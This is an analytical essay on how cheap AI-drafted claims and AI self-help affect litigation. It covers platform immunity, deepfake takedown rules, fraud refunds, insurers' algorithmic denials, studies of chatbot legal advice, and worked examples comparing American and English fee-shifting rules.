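A platform is easier to sue than an anonymous attacker, because it has a known address and money. In the United States, however, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posted. The leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), began when an anonymous person posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts that listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and complained repeatedly to AOL. A federal appeals court held that he couldn't sue the company even though it knew about the posts.

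The immunity doesn't apply to federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and it doesn't protect a company from claims over material that the company helped to create.

The exception for intellectual property has a large practical effect. Researchers at the University of Michigan uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people to X and reported them while posing as the people shown. Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, reports that X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law within 25 hours, but none of the 25 reported under its own policy against nudity without consent within three weeks. This was a small test of one platform, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Copyright is a poor tool for most victims, though, because it normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, who may be the abuser.

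When a company's own software writes the defamatory text, Section 230 may not protect the company, because the words don't clearly come from somebody else. The victim also knows whom to sue. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. The journalist had not believed the accusation, and Walters could not show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had lost anything. If the journalist had published it, Walters would have had a stronger case that he was harmed.

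The makers of image tools now face similar suits. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a group of people were suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok, and that xAI had itself sued one of Grok's users. xAI has also gone to court to block a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nudes, arguing that the law violates the right to free speech. Suits like these can take years, and filing one doesn't remove any images in the meantime.

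### Britain's refund rule

Britain makes banks cover much of the cost of payment fraud. Since October 2024, customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster's British account can usually claim it back from their bank, up to £85,000. The bank normally has to pay within five working days, though it can take longer if it needs more information, and it may deduct up to £100. The bank that received the money then reimburses the customer's bank for half. Banks can refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly careless, and the rule doesn't cover card payments, cryptocurrency or transfers abroad.

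A victim who qualifies can skip nearly every step in the table above. She doesn't have to find the fraudster, and the bank is a British company that can pay. The rule also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers, which an individual victim's lawsuit would not do. American banks generally have to refund transfers made by a thief, but they don't have to refund those a customer was tricked into making.

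The main objection to bank refunds is that customers end up with higher charges or slower payments. British victims lost about £450 million to this kind of fraud in 2024, or around £8 per adult, so customers would pay only about that much a year if banks refunded all of it and passed on the whole cost. Extra checks on honest payments might bother people more. Refunds may also make some customers less careful, and they don't recover anything from the fraudster. If they lead to more attempts, customers will pay more. The £8 figure may not hold if AI makes fraud several times more common.

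American regulators are also looking at platforms' role in fraud. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to change its impersonation rule to cover the way platforms target advertisements, according to Newsroom America.

### The 48-hour removal rule

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of people without their consent. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request has to identify the image, state a good-faith belief that the person didn't consent and give contact details, according to the National Law Review. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reports that the FTC can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.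 Victims can't sue a platform under the Act, but they can report it to the FTC.

Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and platforms and found that all except Apple's App Store had a way to report fake intimate images by the deadline, though some were hard to find and Bluesky required an account. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 websites in May. No FTC case against a platform for missing the 48-hour limit appears to have become public by early December, and there are no good figures on how many images platforms have removed or how quickly.

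Criminal enforcement has moved faster. By June the Justice Department had won its first conviction and seized two web domains that published forged intimate images, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). In September a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison, the first sentence under the Act. Cole's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026) reports that his crimes also included threats of violence against numerous victims, so a case about images alone would probably bring a much shorter sentence.

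A victim who mainly wants an image gone can use the removal rule without knowing who posted it or waiting for a court, as a lawsuit against the attacker would require. But she has to find every copy herself. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims, who found platforms' reporting systems hostile, opaque and ineffective. Those interviews took place before the new rule, which should at least make platforms respond more often.

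Li told Hindi that victims still have to search for the images, document them, report them, and start again when they reappear on another site. Software can also produce many different images of the same person, and the duty to remove identical copies doesn't cover new ones. If each of the 100,000 deepfakes Hilton described needed its own five-minute request, the work would take about four years of full-time labour. Enforcement parity therefore fails even though each request costs almost nothing. Images in private groups are even harder to remove because the victim may never see them, and some sites will ignore the law.

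### False notices

The 48-hour rule gives platforms a strong reason to remove first and check later. If the FTC fined every failure at the maximum, ignoring a request with a 1% chance of being valid would cost a platform $531 on average. The platform risks almost nothing by removing a lawful post, because the Act protects platforms that remove content by mistake in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries about false reports targeting trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech.

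Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that the Act doesn't require platforms to let users appeal and has no penalty for requests made in bad faith. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that systems of this kind attract abusive requests. AI can write a false notice as easily as a true one, so the rule that helps victims get images removed also makes it easy to attack people with false notices. There is little evidence yet on how often this happens, since platforms have not had to publish the numbers.

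Platforms may soon have to remove more kinds of material. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would require platforms to take down deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would cover much more than intimate images, and it would be harder to separate parody and news reporting from abuse.

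An appeal process and a penalty for knowingly false notices would help people whose lawful posts are removed. Without them, a victim might try to sue whoever sent the notice. If the sender gave false contact details, the victim would have to start by filing a complaint against an unnamed defendant, "John Doe".

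## Does giving people AI of their own restore the balance?

The program that drafts a weak claim for $20 can draft the reply for about the same price. In the $1,500 dispute where the plaintiff has a 10% chance of winning, hiring a lawyer to fight the claim cost the defendant $1,650 on average, so she was better off paying. If she drafts her own papers with AI, fighting costs her about $170 on average, and she has no reason to pay a nuisance demand for more than that. Even if she loses 30% of the time because she argues worse than a lawyer would, fighting costs her $470 on average.

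The defendant's AI makes each attack cheaper to answer, but the plaintiff still has a reason to sue because he expects to gain $130 before court fees. Most of the defendant's remaining cost is her time. If a hearing takes a day of work worth $150 to her, ten such claims cost her $3,200 and take two working weeks, plus any court fees.

The British law reform charity JUSTICE surveyed 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 16.3% of them had asked a chatbot for help (*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*). Some people have won with this kind of help. Lynn White, who was behind on payments for her mobile home in Long Beach, California, lost her eviction case with a court-appointed lawyer, then appealed without one, using ChatGPT and Perplexity to research the law and draft her replies. The Independent reports that she overturned the eviction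 notice and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. People who lose with AI's help are less likely to get into the news, so her case shows only that such a win is possible.

### What a human lawyer adds

Randomised trials of human legal help give a better idea of what to expect. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court. All of them could get limited help, such as a session on how to fill in the court forms. The researchers offered some of them, chosen at random, a legal aid lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with about a third of the rest. They also gained more financially, an average of 9.4 months' rent compared with 1.9.

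The tenants with limited help got assistance with their papers and advice on what to say, which is roughly what a chatbot offers now. Nobody spoke for them in court or negotiated with the landlord's lawyer, and about two-thirds of them lost their homes. The trial was small and covered one legal aid provider, but it gives reason to doubt that a well-drafted answer is most of what a lawyer provides.

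A sister trial, however, found no statistically significant difference between full representation and a "lawyer for the day" in a specialised housing court (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*). J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* suggests that the one-day program may have been unusually good. Housing specialists also led the mediation sessions forcefully, and the judge encouraged settlement, which may have left a lawyer with less to do. Limited help may therefore be enough where the court does more to resolve cases, but in this trial even the limited help came from a human lawyer at the court.

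Self-help tools have a poorer record when no person helps tenants use them. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) describes an Arizona study in which tenants received a link to a website where they could look up defences, sign up for reminders and download an answer the site had filled in for them. The link had no effect on attendance or results overall. Hispanic tenants who received it became more likely to face an order removing them from their homes, and tenants of corporate landlords became less likely to have the case dismissed.

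The researchers suspect that some tenants fought cases they would otherwise have settled by paying, and that their landlords retaliated. Findings about subgroups can easily arise by chance when the overall effect is zero, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the website didn't help. The site was not a chatbot and couldn't respond to questions, but it made drafting a legal answer almost free.

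### AI for lawyers and caseworkers

The gains from AI are clearer when a trained person uses it. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial of AI on legal analysis. They gave 59 law students realistic tasks, some with GPT-4 and some without, and graded the work blind. Students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. A 2025 trial of newer tools, including models that reason step by step, found productivity gains of about 30% to over 100%, according to *Silicon Formalism* (2026). A 30% gain cuts an hour's task to about 46 minutes, and a 100% gain cuts it to 30.

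AI tools have shown promising results in legal aid offices, but the evidence relies on what staff reported about themselves. Chien and Kim (2025), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave 91 people paid AI tools for up to two months. Afterwards 90% said they were more productive, although only a quarter reported a medium to high gain, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*. The staff mostly used the tools for low-risk work such as summaries, first drafts and translation into plain English. A random subset also received extra support, including office hours and examples from colleagues, and did significantly better on a range of measures.

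In an evaluation, caseworkers who help people claim public benefits were 40% more accurate on average when they had a chatbot designed for them, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The gains were largest in the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, however, caseworkers used the chatbot less as time went on.

By making legal aid staff faster, AI could help some of the people they now turn away. Legal aid offices help about 1.9 million people a year and reject about 1.8 million eligible applicants. If drafting takes 40% of a lawyer's time and AI halves it, the offices could help 25% more people, or roughly 475,000 a year. That would be a large improvement, but it would still leave out most of those now rejected, as well as the millions who never apply.

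### AI for people on their own

No randomised trial appears to have given self-represented people a chatbot and followed their cases to the end. The evidence about lay users comes from tests of the advice chatbots give and from people's own accounts.

People who ask a chatbot for legal advice may leave out important facts. Lawyers question new clients because clients often don't know which facts matter. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 undergraduates in China read about a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. Law students included 86.6% of the important details, while other students included 68.1%. The sample is tiny, but a missing date or signature could change the answer to a legal question.

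In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) turned 65 court decisions about unlicensed advisers into test conversations and ran them through 23 models. Four lawyers reviewed ten conversations each and found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts, and that some immigration advice could have alerted officials who wanted to deport the user. The models were also less likely to suggest seeing a lawyer after the first exchange. But 40 conversations is a small sample, and the study did not compare the chatbots' advice with what a legal aid lawyer says in a ten-minute call. Escher and colleagues think it is unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than no help.

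Lay people are badly placed to catch AI's legal errors. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), participants read answers to questions about traffic, planning and property law, some from ChatGPT and some from British lawyers. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's answers. The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so they may have been right to. In federal court, though, judges dismiss complaints with signs of AI somewhat more often than other complaints, so a judge may reject a document that its author found convincing.

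### People who never answer

A chatbot can't draft a court answer for someone who never asks for one. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that more than half of tenants in Los Angeles County eviction cases filed no answer in 2023, and about a third of the cases ended in a default judgment. About 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with 14% of tenants. Tenants told the researchers they struggled to understand notices and deadlines and to find reliable help.

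These tenants need something that reaches them before the deadline. In Los Angeles, a randomised trial is testing redesigned paper notices, text reminders and free online access to court papers. Bernal and Caspi (2026) registered the trial in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* to measure how many tenants file an answer, find a lawyer or lose by default, and it is due to end in December 2027. The result is hard to predict, because mail from the court doubled participation in debt cases in Boston, while a link to a website did not increase attendance in Arizona. Software that checks a creditor's papers could protect even defendants who do not respond, but only if the court uses it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that such software made reviewers of debt cases faster and more accurate.

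### Rules against unlicensed advice

State laws on the unauthorised practice of law let anyone explain the law in general, but only licensed lawyers apply it to a particular person's situation. The laws are meant to protect the public from incompetent advisers, whom clients usually can't sue for malpractice. But Escher and colleagues note that lawyers start more of the enforcement complaints than consumers do. Most enforcement officials also report few cases of serious harm in a given year.

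The nonprofit Upsolve has been fighting New York's version of these laws since 2022. It wants to train volunteers such as the Reverend John Udo-Okon to give free advice to people sued over debts. These defendants can choose their defences by ticking boxes on a state form, but few people without legal training know that one of the options, "laches", means an unreasonable delay in suing. The state treats free, one-to-one advice about the form as illegal.

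A federal judge ruled that the First Amendment protected the volunteers' advice and let the program operate. The Second Circuit overturned that order in *Upsolve v. James* (2025) because the judge had applied the wrong legal test. In March 2026 another judge dismissed the case (Kaplan, *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, 2026). He found that the state has a substantial interest in protecting people from incompetent representation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group's Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026). The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objects that under this ruling no evidence could ever show that such a law restricts too much speech. The Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's 2025 decision, and the case is now back before the Second Circuit, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* in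 support of Upsolve.

General chatbots do much of what Upsolve's volunteers are not allowed to do. Escher and colleagues classified 58.4% of the responses in their tests as legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave such advice far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out before Anthropic stopped treating legal advice as a hazard in its model guidelines. The rules therefore weigh most on small organisations that want to build a careful tool for one kind of case. LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents, has faced suits under these laws in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey, and a nonprofit might not survive even one such suit.

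If Nippon Life wins its case against OpenAI, the large companies could become more cautious too. Kalish thinks OpenAI is trying to have it both ways by denying that ChatGPT practises law while praising it for widening access to justice.

Reform has been slow. After a court ruled in 1999 that the program Quicken Family Lawyer was practising law, Texas exempted software with a suitable disclaimer from its ban on unauthorised legal practice, but few states had updated their rules for chatbots by November 2026. Seven states have created a new tier of legal workers who aren't full lawyers. Arizona and Utah went further and let companies offer legal services under modified rules. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan report in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026) that the number of authorised providers in Arizona grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. In Utah it fell from 39 to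 11 after the state's supreme court tightened the entry requirements, although the regulator had received only 20 complaints in total.

Escher and colleagues want authorities to enforce existing laws against chatbot companies or set standards for them. Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom told Law360 that policymakers should consider people whose only alternative to an imperfect tool is to face a bank or corporate landlord with no help (*ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026)). They disagree on whether to compare a chatbot with a lawyer or with no help. For a tenant who can't get a lawyer, the right comparison is with no help, but the Arizona study is a reason not to assume that help is always better than none. Letting groups like Upsolve build supervised tools, and requiring them to report what happens to their users, would produce the missing evidence.

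### When both sides have AI

Curl and colleagues separate what legal work produces, such as motions and contracts, from the results that clients want. If a case depends on which side argues better, a defendant's improved brief helps less once the plaintiff's brief has improved too. Both sides then do more work for the same result, and the savings from AI disappear.

Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery, the stage at which each side demands documents from the other. Digital search could have made discovery cheap, but the volume of documents grew, and lawyers wore each other down by requesting and handing over large numbers of them. Discovery still makes up a third to a half of the cost of cases that use it. Large companies' average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. But these figures come from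 the companies themselves, and Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence can't show what digitisation caused.

The argument applies best to disputes where each side can keep adding filings, such as custody fights or claims about an employer's motives. It is much weaker when one fact decides the case. If a debt is too old to sue over, the date of the last payment settles the matter, so a longer brief doesn't help the collector. Curl and colleagues also accept that simple legal questions and page limits restrict how far the race can go.

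The argument also assumes that both sides already take part in the case, but most people sued over debts do not. A defendant's first answer therefore helps her far more than a tenth motion helps the company suing her. So far there is little sign that AI is getting such people to take part, and the number of self-represented defendants in federal court has fallen.

Accounts on Reddit suggest that people who use AI still do worse when the other side has a lawyer. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), users who had relied on AI reported success in 50.0% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8% where the opponent had one. People choose which stories to post, and opponents may hire lawyers mainly for harder cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much a lawyer helps against an AI-assisted opponent.

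### Insurers' denials and patients' appeals

Health insurance in the United States shows what happens when both sides automate. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system called PxDx to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna responded that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures.

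Few patients appeal when a health insurer refuses to cover their care. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that the federal government pays to cover older and disabled people, denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health policy group KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. On HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they appealed.

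The 81.7% success rate of appeals probably overstates how many denials are wrong, because patients with strong cases and determined doctors are more likely to appeal. Plans also reverse some denials only after a doctor sends a missing record. But successful appeals reversed only about 306,000 of the 3.2 million denials. If the other denials were half as likely to be reversed on appeal, appealing them all would have reversed about 1.15 million more.

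AI is well suited to appealing health insurance denials. Fight Health Insurance, a free program by the software engineer Holden Karau, and Claimable, a company that charges about $40, turn a denial letter and a patient's details into an appeal that cites medical research and the terms of the policy. The patient already knows who denied the claim, and the insurer has the money to pay. She doesn't need to go to a hearing, and if the insurer refuses again, an independent reviewer can usually look at the case. The limited evidence on these tools' success rates comes mostly from their makers.

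Insurers could automate their replies as well, but more appeals would still cost them money. Suppose a plan wrongly denies 100 requests worth $1,000 each and reverses ten on appeal. It keeps $90,000. If AI triples the number of successful appeals, the plan keeps $70,000, minus the cost of handling them. Wrongful denial becomes less profitable but still makes money, because a successful appeal gets the patient only the treatment the plan already owed her.

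In the best-known lawsuit over these systems, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. They alleged that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care and that 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. That 90% has the same selection problem as the Medicare figures. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue, because the policies said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on how often the algorithm was wrong.

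Regulators have allowed the software but limited how insurers use it. Federal guidance from February 2024 lets Medicare Advantage plans use an algorithm as long as they base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary. Neither rule sets a minimum time for the clinician's review. In January 2026, the federal government itself began a pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare. It pays the companies a share of the savings.

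### Attacks that AI can answer

AI helps people most when an attack comes in writing from a known opponent and a document can defeat it, as with a denied insurance claim, a demand letter, or a debt suit over the wrong amount. The person in the right mainly lacked the skill or money to write a good reply, and she can fairly easily spot a chatbot's mistake if she has the document in front of her. AI helps less when the case depends on a hearing or a negotiation, as evictions often do, or when the opponent is willing to keep filing.

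Having AI of their own does very little for people who never see the court papers or who have to find an anonymous fraudster, and it cannot make a defendant pay who has no money or assets to collect. When weak claims arrive in large numbers, AI makes each reply cheaper, but every hearing still takes up a day, and the people who send the claims lose almost nothing when the claims fail.

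## Would making the loser pay stop cheap claims?

A failed claim costs its sender little partly because of the American rule, under which each side pays its own lawyer. Under the English rule, which most Western countries follow in some form, the loser pays for both. AI has cut plaintiffs' costs but not defendants', so making plaintiffs liable for both if they lose would restore much of the risk that AI removed. But the rule works only if the loser can pay and the winner has legal fees to recover, and in small disputes one of these conditions is often not met.

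### Three rules and one $1,500 dispute

In the $1,500 dispute, a lawyer charges either side $1,500 to see the case through, and AI drafts the plaintiff's papers for $20. Under the English rule, a plaintiff with a lawyer and a 90% chance of winning can expect an average award of $1,350. He also has a 10% chance of paying both lawyers, which costs him $300 on average. The expected value of his claim is therefore $1,050, compared with minus $150 when each side pays its own lawyer.

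A plaintiff who uses AI and has a 10% chance of winning can expect an average award of $150. If the loser pays both sides' legal costs, he also has a 90% chance of paying his own $20 and the defendant's $1,500, or $1,368 on average. The rule therefore lowers the expected value of his claim from $130 to −$1,218.

Under one-way fee shifting, only one side has to pay the other's legal fees if it loses. In the usual American form, a losing defendant pays the plaintiff's fees, but a losing plaintiff pays only their own. Some laws instead let only winning defendants recover their fees.

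| Rule | 90% claim, with a lawyer | 10% claim, drafted with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | $1,350 − $1,500 = −$150 | $150 − $20 = +$130 |
| English | $1,350 − 10% × $3,000 = +$1,050 | $150 − 90% × $1,520 = −$1,218 |
| One-way, for winning plaintiffs | $1,350 − 10% × $1,500 = +$1,200 | $150 − 90% × $20 = +$132 |
| One-way, for winning defendants | $1,350 − $1,500 − 10% × $1,500 = −$300 | $150 − $20 − 90% × $1,500 = −$1,220 |

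The English rule also removes the plaintiff's power to extract a nuisance settlement. *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) uses a standard model in which the two sides split whatever they save by avoiding a trial. Under the American rule, the plaintiff with a 10% chance of winning expects to gain $130 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $1,650, so they would settle for $890. Under the English rule, the plaintiff expects to lose $1,218 and the defendant only $302, so the defendant has no reason to offer a settlement.

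In the same model, a plaintiff does better under the English rule only if his chance of winning is higher than the defendant's share of the total legal costs. When each side pays a lawyer $1,500, that share is 50%. When the plaintiff instead spends $20 on AI, it is 98.7%, so the English rule makes nearly every AI-assisted plaintiff worse off, including those with good claims. The 90% claim is still well worth bringing with AI, though its expected gain falls from $1,330 to $1,198. But the chance of winning at which a suit breaks even rises from 1.3% to just over 50%, and many reasonable claims fall between those figures.

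This assumes the loser can pay. If the plaintiff with the 10% claim is judgment-proof, losing costs him only his own $20, so his claim is worth $132 ($150 minus 90% of $20). Fighting him with a lawyer would cost the defendant $1,652 on average, so she would do better to pay the $1,500 he demands.

But the suit loses money on average if the defendant has more than about a 10% chance of collecting her fees from the plaintiff. The English rule could therefore deter a plaintiff with a steady wage even if he thinks he would probably avoid paying.

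### Florida's experiment with doctors

The best American evidence comes from Florida, which applied the loser-pays English rule to medical malpractice claims between 1980 and 1985. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that under the rule plaintiffs won more often at trial, juries awarded them more, and settlements were larger. They concluded that the claims that reached trial or settlement were stronger on average.

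The English rule also affects which cases settle. If it sends more cases to trial, the trials before and after the change involve different kinds of dispute, and the average award could rise even if nobody held back a weak claim. Helland and Yoon reanalyzed Florida's insurance records with more years of data and a method that accounts for this. They estimated what share of the trials under the English rule would have settled under the American rule. They then removed that share of trials in two separate calculations, first assuming the extra trials had the highest awards and then assuming they had the lowest. The true effect should lie between the two results.

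They found that both the median trial award and the average settlement rose under the English rule. The settlement result did not hold under their most extreme assumptions, and they found no clear difference in defence costs. The published 2017 version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, reports that both the mean and the median settlement rose.

Larger settlements are only weak evidence that there were fewer bad claims, because a defendant with a poor case should pay more to settle anyway once she might also owe the plaintiff's legal fees. The higher trial awards are better evidence, assuming the recorded awards leave out those fees.

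Plaintiffs seem to have liked the English rule. Many of those injured in 1984 rushed to file in August and September 1985, just before Florida went back to the American rule. Doctors had campaigned for the English rule, but by 1985 they were campaigning against it, after a court ordered a Florida doctor to pay a multimillion-dollar fee to the other side's lawyers.

Florida's results fit the theory, but malpractice suits are very different from a $1,500 claim drafted by a chatbot. The sums are large, and the plaintiffs' lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so they already turn away weak cases. Florida also excused insolvent losers from paying, so the experiment can't show how the rule affects plaintiffs who can't pay.

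### Why England spares small claims

England mostly does not apply its loser-pays rule to disputes this small. Most claims of up to £10,000 go to the small claims track, where the winner can normally recover court fees, a small fixed sum for starting the claim, travel costs, up to £95 a day in lost earnings and up to £750 for an expert. The loser doesn't pay for the winner's lawyer unless the loser has behaved unreasonably.

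England doesn't apply its full loser-pays rule to small claims, so that people can bring or defend them without a lawyer. Under the full rule, someone in a £1,500 dispute could end up owing twice that in legal fees, and a side with a lawyer could use that threat against a side without one. England has also moved away from open-ended costs in larger cases. Since October 2023, it has fixed the amount that winners can recover for their lawyers in most claims of up to £100,000. Its specialist court for smaller intellectual property disputes also caps costs. *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021) treats that court's system as a midpoint between the English and American rules.

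A person who files a weak £1,500 claim in England therefore risks little more than an American does. This may partly explain why claims under £500 could rise 21% in a year in a country known for making losers pay.

The £95 for lost earnings may be the most useful part of the English system. Suppose each side drafts its papers with AI for $20 and the defendant loses a day's wages, worth $150, to attend the hearing. If the loser had to cover those wages and both sides' drafting, the claim with a 10% chance of winning would lose the plaintiff $21 on average. This rule would stop only the weakest claims, because suing becomes profitable once the chance of winning passes about 11%. But it would compensate the defendant for what may be her largest cost, and it would rarely deter anyone with a good claim.

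### Winners without lawyers and people who never answer

American courts generally award self-represented winners nothing for their work. In *Kay v. Ehrler* (1991), a lawyer represented himself and won a civil rights case over a Kentucky ballot law. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover a lawyer's fee, because Congress meant such awards to encourage people to hire independent counsel. Lower courts had already refused fees to self-represented people who weren't lawyers. The ruling covered one statute, but courts have generally applied its reasoning to others.

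The loser-pays rule and AI for defendants therefore weaken each other. Under the English rule, a defendant who hires a $1,500 lawyer poses a serious financial risk to the plaintiff. If she defends herself with a chatbot, she can pass on at most $20, and a claim with a 10% chance of winning is worth $114 to the plaintiff ($150 minus 90% of the two sides' $40 in costs). She is much better off than she would be without an affordable defense, but the next plaintiff has almost as much reason to sue as before.

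Loser-pays rules also discourage cautious people with good claims. With AI drafting, a plaintiff risks losing only $20 under the American rule but $1,520 under the English rule. A claim with a 60% chance of winning would still be worth $292 on average under the English rule, down from $880. A tenant who couldn't pay a $1,520 bill might sensibly decide not to sue, while a company with hundreds of cases could rely on the average and would sue every time.

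England dealt with this fear in personal injury cases by adopting a one-way rule in 2013. An injured person who loses normally pays none of the defendant's legal costs out of her own pocket, but she can still have to pay if the court finds that she was fundamentally dishonest or that her claim had no reasonable grounds.

These rules don't help people who lose by default. A person who never answers a debt suit has no legal costs to recover, and under the English rule she could owe the collector's costs on top of the debt. The rule might also discourage her from answering. If the collector's lawyer would charge $1,500 for a contested $1,500 case, defending herself and losing could leave her owing $3,000 instead of $1,500. England's fixed costs limit this risk.

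Many American credit contracts already let the lender add its lawyers' fees to what the borrower owes. In California, such a clause lets whichever side wins recover its fees, which helps a borrower who hires a lawyer and defeats the claim.

### Rules aimed at one kind of defendant

Congress and the states have mostly avoided the English rule and written one-way fee rules for particular kinds of cases. Under the federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a collector that breaks the law, for example by demanding more than a consumer owes, must pay the consumer's lawyer if the consumer sues and wins. The consumer pays the collector's lawyer only if she sued in bad faith to harass the collector. A lawyer can therefore take a strong case without charging the consumer and expect the collector to pay. This makes it possible to enforce small claims that no one could afford to bring under the American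 rule, as long as the consumer and a lawyer find each other.

Similarly, under federal employment discrimination law, a winning employee normally recovers fees, but a winning employer recovers them only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless (*Christiansburg Garment v. EEOC*, 1978). Employers who defeat weak suits brought by people without lawyers therefore usually pay for their own defence.

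Critics argue that one-way fee rules invite bad claims. Florida used to make insurers pay the legal fees of policyholders who sued them and won, but repealed that law in 2023. The Washington Legal Foundation (2023), which campaigns for business interests, said the old rule had encouraged "specious or de minimis claims" because insurers could not recover their own fees when they won.

The $1,500 example supports only part of this. With a lawyer, the 10% claim would still lose the plaintiff $1,200 on average under the old kind of rule, so he has no reason to bring it. The rule does make claims with better than even odds worth taking to a lawyer, including very small ones. Some of those will fail, and the insurer will have paid to defeat them. But a "de minimis" claim is small, not necessarily bad. A policyholder whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay her $1,500 now has to pay her own lawyer.

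Anti-SLAPP laws protect defendants instead. A SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit meant to punish someone for speaking, such as a builder's defamation claim against a customer who posted an honest bad review. Most states have some form of anti-SLAPP law. In California, the defendant can file an early motion, which usually halts the expensive exchange of documents. The plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning. If he can't, the judge ends the case and orders him to pay the defendant's legal fees.

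This is close to the bottom row of the table, in which the 10% claim is worth minus $1,220. Its advantage over ordinary fee shifting is that it ends the case early even if the plaintiff never pays. But it covers only claims over protected speech, and the defendant still needs someone to write the motion. Defendants can also abuse the motion, which AI makes cheaper to write too. A defendant who really did defame someone can file it, lose, and appeal at once, which may hold up an honest plaintiff for months or longer.

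### Offers of judgment

A defendant can also try to make it costly to refuse a reasonable settlement. Under Rule 68 of the federal court rules, she can formally offer a sum to end the case. If the plaintiff refuses it and then wins less, he has to pay the costs she ran up after the offer. Those costs normally don't include lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court also decided in *Delta Air Lines v. August* (1981) that the rule doesn't apply if the plaintiff loses outright, so a defendant who defeats an unfounded claim gets nothing under the rule.

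The rule matters more where the plaintiff has a statutory right to fees. In a 2019 Second Circuit case, Kayheem Lilly, who had sued New York City over his treatment by the police, accepted the city's offer of $10,001 plus his lawyers' fees up to the date of the offer. Defendants make such offers partly to limit how much of the plaintiff's legal fees they must pay.

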